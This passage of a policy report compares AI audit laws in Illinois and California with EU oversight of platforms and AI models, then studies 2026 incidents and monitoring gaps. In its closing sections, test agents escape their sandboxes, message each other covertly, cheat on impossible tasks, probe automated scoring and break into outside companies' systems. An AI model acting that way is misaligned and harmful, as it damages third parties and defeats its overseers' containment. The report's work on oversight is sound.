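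Giving allies seats would also conflict with secrecy. Officials would probably classify some test results, and Thomas points out that foreign nationals cannot get the American security clearances that such tests require. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore publish simple ratings, give the developer fuller findings in confidence, and classify the most dangerous details.

A foreign official who saw only the rating would have to take the rest on trust. Allied governments are more likely to accept the results if they can repeat some of the tests themselves. Britain is well placed to do that because its AI testing institute has a far larger budget than CAISI.

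## Illinois and California: audit duties and auditor registers

While federal officials argued about a new regulator, two states passed laws on auditing AI developers. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028, but it will not license the auditors. California will register auditors and officially recognise the most expert ones, but developers there do not have to hire an auditor.

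Both states built on California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The Governor of California (2025) linked the act to a report by AI experts he had convened. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. New York and then Illinois adopted much the same definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

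### The Illinois audit

In May 2026, the Illinois Senate passed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) by 52 votes to 5, and the House passed it by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, making Illinois the first state to require a yearly outside audit of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

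The audit duty applies to a developer that has begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Later fine-tuning counts towards the operations total, so a company can pass the compute threshold by fine-tuning an existing model. As under the FRONTIER Act, a rich company with little revenue would be exempt from the audit.

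Most of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A developer that grows past the revenue threshold after that has 90 days before the duty applies. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the first report.

The auditor must decide whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the Act on safety frameworks. That section lists ten subjects a framework must address, including the security of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer decides what to promise on each, so a developer that promises little can pass easily, as under the White House accord. If the developer breaks a promise, the auditor must describe the lapse and the reason for it.

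The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough authority. This could be the most useful part of the report, because controls can be weak even when the developer has kept all its promises. But the Act does not specify how deeply the auditor must look, so one auditor might only read documents while another provides something close to AAL-2 assurance.

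The audit does not have to cover the rules on reporting incidents, which are in a different section. An auditor who learned that managers had hidden an incident from the state could still mention it as a failure of internal controls.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that also sells the developer consulting services could do the audit. The Act also does not expressly stop an auditor from reviewing controls it helped to design. Auditors must have experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety. They must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but few such standards exist for frontier AI.

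Auditors can see all the materials they reasonably need, without redactions, but the developer may require them to work on its premises and may restrict what they copy or write down. These limits help prevent theft, but they would make it hard to check the auditor later, because an auditor who could not take notes would have little to show an inspector. The Act mentions only access to "materials", whereas the FRONTIER Act would expressly give verifiers access to staff and systems.

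Employees may also hesitate to help the auditor. The Act protects safety staff who report a serious danger to state or federal officials, or to certain people inside the company, but not those who report it to the auditor. The state's general whistleblower law might fill some of this gap, but an engineer who remembered the dismissals at OpenAI would want clearer protection.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The developer may remove trade secrets and anything that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why. It must keep the full report for as long as it offers the model, plus five years.

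State officials can request the report, but the Act again entitles them only to the redacted version, so they learn no more from it than the public does. The Act exempts full reports and auditors' working papers from public-records requests if the state obtains them, so legislators evidently expected that officials might sometimes do so, perhaps through a lawsuit.

The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to get an audit, making false statements about catastrophic risk and breaking the company's own framework. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Weak controls are not a violation in themselves, and the Act sets no penalty for a careless auditor.

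If federal law required equivalent audits and incident reports, Illinois could let developers follow that law instead. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would override the Illinois audit duty altogether.

### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

In 2025, California legislators rewrote SB 813 as a plan to certify AI models, and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records how the plan then changed. At first, the attorney general would have appointed private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three-year terms to certify models. If a certified model injured someone, the developer could have used the certificate as a defence against liability. An amendment weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove.

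By January 2026 the bill no longer included the presumption either. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, the non-profit behind the model legislation on IVOs, as the source of the January version, which would have created a state commission on AI standards. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, a later version would have had the commission write minimum standards for legal compliance and more demanding ones for safety. The legislature then dropped the commission and gave its remaining work to the Government Operations Agency, which handles much of the state's administration. Newsom signed the bill, without the liability shield, on 9 September 2026.

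The final law lets the Government Operations Agency recognise auditors as IVOs if they have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical staff and are independent of the companies they assess. An IVO may charge those companies market rates, as long as its fees do not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending IVOs for reasons such as a conflict of interest or poor cybersecurity.

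Each year an IVO must send the agency and the legislature a report on its methods, its funding and any changes to its application. The law does not require it to report what it found at any developer. The law also states that nobody has to hire an IVO in order to develop or sell AI in California. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, describes the scheme as voluntary and flexible.

If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit met a recognised standard is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Lawyers writing for Mondaq find the phrase unclear but think courts may count an audit in the company's favour. An audit could also hurt the company, because an injured person's lawyers would probably demand the report. If it listed a flaw that the company never fixed, they could use it to show that managers knew. A cautious developer might therefore prefer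 not to have an audit.

Without the shield, a developer has less reason to hire an IVO. Customers or insurers might still ask for one, and six companies have already committed to hiring outside auditors under the White House accord, though those auditors need not be IVOs. Removing the shield was still probably right, because California had no standards for certifying a frontier model and a lenient certificate could have left injured people without compensation.

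### California's register of auditors

Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. It applies to audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer or carry out such an audit in California without registering with the Government Operations Agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Audits under the White House accord might not be covered, because they check only whether a company's controls work as the company intends. But SB 53 requires developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so many of the same controls may also be needed to comply with state law.

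The independence rules are stricter than those in Illinois:

- An auditor cannot have a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable audit fee does not count.
- It cannot assess a system or control that it helped to design or run.
- It cannot assign anyone who had significant responsibility for the subject of the audit at the client during the previous 12 months.
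- Nobody working on the audit may seek or accept a job with the client while it is under way.

An earlier version of the law would have barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after the audit. The final law lets them join the company the day after they finish, so it does not prevent one of the most common causes of auditor capture.

The audit report must give the audit's scope, its results and the evidence for them, and, where appropriate, measures to fix each deficiency. The auditor must also state whether the developer followed its internal safety rules, and describe anything the auditor could not assess and any important gaps in its access. For example, the report would have to record a developer's refusal to let the auditor interview its security staff. The auditor must keep the report and the supporting evidence for at least ten years.

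AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report only to the client. The agency can investigate an auditor after someone complains, and can obtain the information it reasonably needs to decide whether the auditor broke the law, which might sometimes include the report. But the law does not create routine inspections like the PCAOB's, so officials depend on a complaint from someone who knows the audit was bad, usually an employee of the auditor or the client. AB 1405 bars auditors from punishing staff who complain, which should make them more willing to come forward.

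The agency can remove a bad auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards automatically satisfy most of the independence and reporting rules, and the California Board of Accountancy handles violations by those in good standing. Large accounting firms could therefore enter the AI audit market under a regulator with more experience in accounting than in AI.

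Illinois requires developers to be audited, while California does not but has stricter independence rules for the auditors it registers. A developer could bring its Illinois audit under those rules by choosing a California-registered auditor, and Illinois could amend its law to require this. Either way, officials would still see only the redacted report.

### The executive order and the November report

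Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026). It cites AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months, and gives the Government Operations Agency earlier deadlines. The agency must publish its requirements for IVOs by 1 May 2027 instead of the start of 2028, and open the register by 1 December 2027 instead of the start of 2029. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins in January 2029, so registration will be optional for 13 months.

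A governor can hurry an agency but cannot make developers hire anyone without a new law. The order therefore also asked for recommendations, developed with national experts, on four possible changes:

1. Large developers would have IVOs working inside their labs, carrying out periodic audits and evaluations.
2. IVOs would verify the safety frameworks, model reports and risk assessments that developers already have to file.
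3. Every frontier model would have a "kill switch" that an IVO regularly tested.
4. Developers would have to report more kinds of incident in which a model escapes control.

The last change responds to a gap that also exists in Illinois law. Under both states' laws, theft of model weights or loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it injures or kills someone or causes a catastrophe. Deception by a model counts only if it substantially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems are not known to have injured anyone, so OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report.

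The experts were Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Hadfield's work on regulatory markets had helped to inspire IVOs. The Government Operations Agency consulted them and the Office of Emergency Services for its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, dated 16 November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the proposals. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent verifiers would check them throughout training, development and use. Such continuous checks would probably require permanent access to a developer's systems, even if the verifiers did not work on site.

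The report's proposals would also change who receives the findings. Licensed IVOs would turn the state's standards into tests and give regulators the unredacted results, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. California officials would then learn considerably more than Illinois officials will from their state's audits.

Developers might also no longer choose their verifiers. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California would consider assigning evaluations itself, much as Gujarat's regulator assigned pollution auditors. Rif Saurous, who works for METR, had told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that the work continues. This testimony from a leading evaluator's employee is useful evidence that the pressure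 exists even where an auditor's staff care about safety.

Other recommendations would cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, and let the state limit the use of AI to design its successors. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research.

Officials could order a developer to shut down a model immediately, but only if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. The order would take effect before court review, though the developer could ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that would work and lift the order once the danger passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what had happened.

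None of this is binding yet. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December, but Newsom is about to leave office, so most of those bills would need the signature of his successor, Xavier Becerra.

### What state officials can do

The laws already on the books give officials in both states much weaker powers:

| | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | The emergency management agency and the attorney general, within 72 hours | The Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days |
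| Who must receive the audit report | The same two offices, with redactions | The client only |
| Who can investigate an auditor | No office named | The Government Operations Agency or the accountancy board |
| Who can inspect a developer or test its models | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who can sue a developer for violations | The attorney general | The attorney general |

Developers also send both states summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. These could give officials early warning of a problem, but developers write them. The Illinois Act does not let officials demand the logs or test results behind a summary that looks too reassuring.

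Suing is the easiest way for officials to see the records behind such summaries, because a court can order a company to hand over documents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents. The case may reveal much about how the company monitored its models, but lawsuits usually start after the damage and can last for years. Neither state's laws let officials start with a private warning and a deadline, the way bank examiners do.

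Neither the Illinois Act nor California's two new laws set a minimum number of technical staff. Illinois can fund some because its emergency management agency must charge large developers for the full cost of administering the Act. Twenty specialists at $200,000 each would cost $4 million a year, or $800,000 for each of five developers. But the agency might struggle to justify that many, since its main duties are to receive reports and write an annual summary. California's registration fees can cover only the reasonable cost of running the register. The November report's proposed surcharge on audit fees would fund CalCompute, a public computing service, not examiners.

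The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends SB 53 as a way to learn about AI risks before writing stricter rules. Developers know the technology best, so the law lets them design their own safeguards but requires them to disclose evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The report argues that much will depend on how California implements the law, including which companies it covers, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports by urgency. It also recommends that the state build up outside evaluation and obtain more information about serious incidents.

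This is a reasonable defence of SB 53 as a first step, but so far California has mostly trusted developers' claims rather than verified them. Officials who receive a vague framework or a reassuring incident report have few ways to check it, and using the new auditors will be optional. It may also be hard to hire enough specialists. One person who wrote the Carnegie report now works at the Office of Emergency Services, but another has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, has joined OpenAI.

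New York's amended RAISE Act follows SB 53's template and has no audit duty, but it creates an office for AI developers inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which already examines banks and insurers. That office may learn about AI more easily than an emergency agency would learn to examine companies. Virginia's HB 797 requires a legislative commission to study how the state could license IVOs. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition, which campaigned for the California laws, expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027. It thinks new verifiers might set up in Virginia because so many technology companies there already work for the federal government.

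## The European Union: platform audits and AI supervision

The European Union has required yearly audits of the largest online platforms since 2023 under the Digital Services Act (DSA), while Illinois will not require audits of frontier developers until 2028. The EU audits have produced two rounds of published reports. The European Commission, the EU's executive, was investigating some of the same companies at the time, so outsiders can compare the auditors' conclusions with the Commission's. The EU's AI Act gives the Commission similar powers over the developers of advanced AI models but does not require an audit.

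### How the platform audits work

The DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook and Wikipedia. Some of their duties are simple, such as promptly telling a user the outcome of a complaint, but others are very open-ended. Article 34 requires platforms to assess the "systemic risks" their services create, for example to elections or children's well-being, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks by reasonable, proportionate and effective means. There were no settled benchmarks for either duty when the law took effect, which makes audits of these duties a useful precedent for AI.

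Article 37 requires each platform to hire and pay an independent auditor every year to check whether it has met each duty. The auditor's fee cannot depend on the result, and the auditor cannot sell the company related services in the 12 months before or after the audit. Britain's Online Safety Act instead lets the regulator commission a review when it wants one, as *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes.

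The platform must send the audit report to the Commission and a national regulator. If the auditor recommends changes, the platform has a month to explain how it will make them or why it refuses. It must publish the report and its explanation within three months of receiving the report. It may remove confidential information from what it publishes, but officials receive the full version, which they do not in Illinois.

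*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules. The platform must give the auditor access to its data, computer systems, staff and offices, and the auditor must attach its contract with the platform to the report. The auditor must reach "reasonable assurance", meaning a high but not absolute level of confidence. Its conclusion on each duty is positive, positive with comments or negative. If it can't reach a conclusion, it must explain why.

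The auditor bases its criteria on the benchmarks that the platform uses. Suppose a platform aims to answer 90% of complaints within a week, and does. An auditor that thinks a week is too long can criticise the target, but its conclusion should still be "positive with comments". The rules require more independent judgement on systemic risks. The auditor must decide whether the platform's measures work, partly by comparing the risks before and after those measures. An auditor that doubts what the platform says must run its own tests.

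### Two rounds of results

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts the results of both rounds:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion positive | 0 | 1 |
| Overall opinion positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion withheld | 2 | 2 |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
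| Conclusions on single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Conclusions on single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

Two more services, the shopping site Temu and the pornography site XNXX, should have published their first audits in 2025 but did not, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

The overall opinions look alarming because a single negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. In its reply to its 2025 audits, Google (2025) complained that its auditor, EY, had found its services compliant with 94% of the audited duties but still had to give every service a negative opinion. The complaint seems fair, because the public learns very little from an overall grade that nearly everyone fails. An AI law would do better to require a separate conclusion on each duty and omit the overall grade.

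KPMG, which carries out some of these audits, sees steady improvement in the results for individual duties. Some of the improvement is probably real, but the percentages leave out every duty on which the auditor withheld a conclusion. A platform's negative conclusion can therefore disappear from the figures if the auditor in the next round withholds a conclusion on that duty. The second round also included four new services. Wikipedia went from having no negative conclusions to having the largest share of any service, although it kept the same auditor.

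Auditors were most critical of a duty that is fairly easy to check. Platforms must promptly tell people who report illegal content what they decided and how to challenge the decision, and in 2025, 43% of conclusions on this duty were negative. On the much vaguer duty to reduce systemic risks, only 9% were negative, 30% were positive, and 43% were positive with comments, while auditors withheld a conclusion in the remaining 17%. The more likely explanation seems to be that auditors hesitate to fail a client without a clear benchmark, though platforms may instead be better at managing systemic risks than at sending notices on time.

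### How the auditors reached their conclusions

Three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the first 19 DSA audits, according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). EY audited five of the eight social media platforms, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. The three firms wrote hundreds of pages, which DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) describes as repetitive.

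Albert read all 19 reports and found that, on systemic risks, auditors mostly checked whether platforms had the right procedures and paperwork. A platform must assess the risks of a major new feature before launching it. At least three auditors, for example, recommended a clearer policy on when to assess features, but did not say whether the platform should have assessed any particular one. An AI auditor could similarly avoid a hard judgment by asking a developer for a policy on retesting models without saying whether a particular update needed a new test.

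The auditors also tested the same duty in very different ways. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The DSA bans advertising based on profiling when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. For Facebook and Instagram, EY interpreted this knowledge as the age the user had stated, so a child who claimed to be an adult would count as one. For YouTube, EY wrote that it had confirmed the platform sorted minors from adults with reasonable accuracy, but it gave no method or error rate.

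TikTok's auditor, KPMG, admitted that it lacked the evidence to tell whether the platform's controls over recommendations had worked throughout the year, because the system kept changing. Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG acknowledged such limits, while other platforms passed despite similar difficulties. This gives auditors a reason not to disclose what they could not check.

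Solarova and colleagues want auditors to use simulated users. An auditor could create accounts that behave like 14-year-olds and record which advertisements they see. This would test what the system does, whereas a policy shows only what the company intends. Their study covers just four reports, and they could not see the confidential annexes, which may describe better tests. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined the audits of all 19 services and also found significant problems, in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency practices.

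### X's auditors and the Commission

The social network X is the best case for comparing private auditors with officials, because two firms audited its compliance with the same duties that the Commission investigated. The Commission opened its investigation in December 2023 and announced preliminary findings on 12 July 2024. The consulting firm FTI finished the first audit about six weeks later. BDO did the second in 2025, and the Commission fined X €120 million that December.

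| Duty | FTI, 2024 | BDO, 2025 | Commission, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to deceive users through design | Insufficient controls | No conclusion | Breach |
| To keep a searchable public record of advertisements | Compliant, with criticisms | No conclusion | Breach |
| To assess and reduce systemic risks | Negative on important parts | No conclusion | Still investigating |

The audit and the Commission's findings conflict most clearly over X's record of advertisements. X's *Independent Audit* (2024), which FTI wrote, concludes that X complied, though it calls the search tool impractical. The Commission tested the tool itself and found that users could search for only one advertiser in one country at a time, and that X made them wait 200 seconds for results the system could produce in 15. It also relied on an outside researcher's study, in which searches returned only about half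 of the advertisements X had shown to a sample of users.

X pointed to the favourable audit in its defence. In its *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), the European Commission replies that it doesn't have to accept an audit's outcome at face value. It also quotes FTI's report against X. The law requires platforms to let third-party software read the advertising record, but FTI got an error message when it tried. X blamed a bug that it said it had fixed on 13 July 2024, the day after the preliminary findings.

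FTI had recorded evidence of a breach and still judged X compliant. Its account of what it tried and what went wrong proved more useful to officials than its conclusion. An AI audit law should therefore give officials the auditor's detailed test results, including failed tests, as well as the final opinion.

FTI and the Commission agreed more closely on deceptive design, but for different reasons. FTI criticised X for having no established process to find manipulative features. The Commission objected to the blue "verified" checkmark, which X had begun selling to users. For years, the checkmark had meant that the company had checked a user's identity. FTI could also have read the Commission's preliminary findings before finishing its audit, so its agreement is only weak confirmation. The Commission found a third breach, over researchers' access to public data.

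X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risks, partly because the Commission's investigation was still open and officials might interpret the law differently. It then replaced FTI with BDO. The DSA allows this, and changing auditors can protect independence. But BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors, in many cases, not to give a conclusion on a duty the Commission is investigating, so X could expect BDO to be less critical than FTI.

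*X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (BDO, 2025) withholds conclusions on ten provisions because, BDO explains, it had not seen enough of the evidence and criteria behind the Commission's case. BDO reached positive conclusions, some with comments, on 51 others. Nothing triggered another 14 provisions during the audit period, so BDO could assess only how X planned to meet them. It gave a negative overall opinion because of the ten provisions on which it reached no conclusion. In the same round, EY audited Facebook and Instagram, which were under similar investigations, but gave no overall opinion.

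Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. That fear is understandable, but it means that an investigation reduces private scrutiny of the duties that worry officials most. The Commission could instead tell auditors to report what they tested and found even when they feel unable to reach a conclusion. It could also require platforms to get its permission before replacing an auditor early, which would make it harder to get rid of a critical one.

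The X case shows that officials need to be able to collect evidence themselves. It can't show how often auditors get things wrong, because X is only one platform and its first auditor was unusually critical. The Commission has collected its own evidence fairly often, though it seldom finishes a case quickly. By January 2026, KPMG had counted 58 requests for information and 15 investigations under the DSA. Three of the investigations had ended, one with the fine against X and two with binding commitments from the companies.

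### The AI Act's rules for advanced models

DSA audits can include some AI products, because the audit rules mention chatbots and other features that platforms build on language models. But those audits concern the platform, and a separate law, the AI Act, covers the models themselves.

The AI Act applies to "general-purpose" models, which can do a wide range of tasks, and has extra rules for those that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that its model is an exception.

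Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack. It can do all of this with its own staff, because the Act does not require an outside auditor.

These duties also depend on the developer supplying the model in the EU. They would probably not cover a model that a company used only for its own research, even though some of the gravest risks may arise from such use.

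The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. In November 2025, it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would delay the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, and put the Commission's AI Office in charge of many products that developers build on their own models. The proposal did not postpone enforcement of the duties on developers of general-purpose models.

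### External evaluation under the Code of Practice

Article 55 is short, so the Commission had independent experts draw up a Code of Practice that explains how to comply. They published it in July 2025 after consulting developers, researchers and civil-society groups. Signing is voluntary. Developers that sign can use the Code to show that they meet their duties, and others must convince the Commission in some other way. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

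Under that chapter, a developer writes a safety framework and gives it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Before releasing a model, the developer normally also sends the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards. Qualified independent evaluators must also test the model, with enough time, information and access to do so properly. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' test questions without permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass the tests.

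One of the Code's two exceptions lets a developer skip the outside evaluation if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process. This saves effort on minor updates, and a clearly more capable model should not qualify. But the developer makes the comparison itself, so the AI Office has to check whether it chose the right tests.

A developer can also go without outside evaluators if it searched early for qualified ones, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. It must then treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

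This second exception is reasonable while so few organisations can do the work, but it could be abused. A developer could offer evaluators two weeks with a restricted version of its model, then say that nobody suitable was available when the best ones declined because they could not learn much from it. The developer has to justify the lack of an outside evaluation in its report, so the AI Office should ask what terms it offered.

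The evaluators test a developer's models but do not examine the company itself. The developer must check at least once a year whether it has followed its own framework and send the result to the AI Office, but it can do the check itself. The Code mentions outside assurance about the developer's risk management only "as appropriate". No independent party therefore has to establish whether the company protected its model weights as promised, or whether managers overrode the safety team.

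### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office can demand any document the Act requires a developer to keep, along with other information it needs to judge compliance. It can evaluate a model if this information is not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel that advises it. For these evaluations, it can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to do the testing.

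The Commission can begin with an informal discussion and accept binding promises from the developer. It can then require safeguards, restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal from the EU market. A developer that breaks the rules, gives false information or refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. American officials cannot take most of these intermediate steps.

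The Commission's powers over AI developers resemble its powers over platforms, but the private layer is very different:

| | Large platforms | AI models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Is outside review compulsory? | Yes, every year | Not by law; the Code requires it, with exceptions |
| Who chooses the reviewer? | The platform | The developer |
| What does the reviewer check? | Compliance with each legal duty | What the model can do and how well its safeguards work |
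| Who sees the results? | Officials in full, the public with redactions | Officials; the public may get a summary |
| What can officials inspect? | Documents, systems and offices | Documents and the model itself |
| What is the largest fine? | 6% of worldwide revenue | 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if higher |

By December 2026 the Commission had held these enforcement powers over AI developers for only four months. A fine that soon would be surprising, since the case against X took nearly two years. Early enforcement is more likely to consist of requests for information and private discussions, which the public may never hear about.

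The Code's approach has one clear advantage over the platform audits. An evaluator who tries to get a model to help design a pathogen learns more about the model's dangers than an auditor who reads the company's policy on pathogens. But the AI Office has no regular outside source of information about the rest of the company. Officials could demand its internal records, though they would first need some reason to ask.

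A compulsory yearly audit of whether developers follow their frameworks would fill much of this gap. The platform audits suggest that, to make it worthwhile, the AI Office should approve the benchmarks before the auditor uses them, and auditors should have to report their test results even during an investigation. The AI Office could then use its power to appoint experts to repeat the tests that looked doubtful.

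## Auditing safety without settled standards

European auditors seldom failed a platform on its vaguest duties. The auditors that AI developers hire under the White House accord will face the same difficulty with vague requirements because, as National Law Review points out, the accord sets no technical standards for what they must test.

One of the promised controls shows how much an auditor could do even without settled standards. Six companies agreed to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal. In December the White House described the same control as keeping models out of systems in "unexpected ways", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The two words would give an auditor different criteria. If a company knows that its agents sometimes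 reach the internet without permission, the next case would be unintended but not unexpected.

An auditor would have three questions about this control:

1. Does it exist everywhere it should?
2. Does it work as the company describes?
3. Is the risk that remains acceptable?

The auditor can use the company's own rules to judge whether a control exists and works. The public should decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because people outside the company bear much of it.

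### The incidents of summer 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. The tests measured how well the models could hack, and OpenAI and Anthropic ran their models without the safeguards included in customers' versions.

OpenAI describes its case in a technical report. Its agents worked in a supposedly isolated environment, but they could fetch software from an internal package store. Some of their tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They used the store to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet.

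| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the package store | An internal team saw messages between agents and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents scanning the network | Responders traced the activity to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that they need not stop it |
| 5 July | After the store crashed, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | Responders took the store offline, but the leaders of incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages |
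| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again, a day after OpenAI resumed its hacking tests | OpenAI did not yet know |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's live systems | OpenAI still did not know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | The public knew of the attack but not that OpenAI's agents were behind it |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to compare stolen credentials with Hugging Face | Both companies now saw the connection |
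| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role | The public |

OpenAI staff had therefore seen warning signs three times before the attack on Hugging Face began. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded earlier to some of these signs. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) had already attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had called in the FBI before OpenAI made the connection.

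Outside researchers then examined part of the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI concluded that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked.

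Anthropic's case had a simpler cause. Irregular, an outside company, ran some of Anthropic's hacking tests in an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection but did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the developer began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The next day it found three break-ins among 141,006 test runs. It told the victims on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. Neither of the two victims it had reached by then had noticed anything.

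That search missed some relevant records. In August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, which dated from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had attacked an outside organisation, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full account once it had all the facts.

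Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. They had little reason to invent embarrassing details, but they could leave incidents out. OpenAI did not disclose that its agents had taken over a German-language wiki until Reuters reported it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. ITPro reports that California's lawsuit alleges OpenAI lost control of its models in 80 incidents, though no court has yet tested that number.

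### Whether the control exists and works

In the spring of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic could truthfully have told an auditor that they monitored their agents. OpenAI had focused its monitoring of models' reasoning more on agents that write code for its staff than on research. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its work on containment and monitoring had overlooked tests, especially those run by outside companies. It generally reviewed only a sample of test records, and only after the tests.

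An auditor should therefore list every place where a company's models run, including contractors' machines, and check whether the control covers each one. This takes time but little judgement.

Testing whether the control works can be just as simple. Anyone who had tried to open a web page from inside Irregular's environment would have discovered the internet connection. OpenAI's weakness was harder to find because its agents used previously unknown software flaws. But an auditor could still have traced the alert of 27 June from the monitoring tool to the staff who received it. The tool worked that day, but the control failed because the staff let the test continue.

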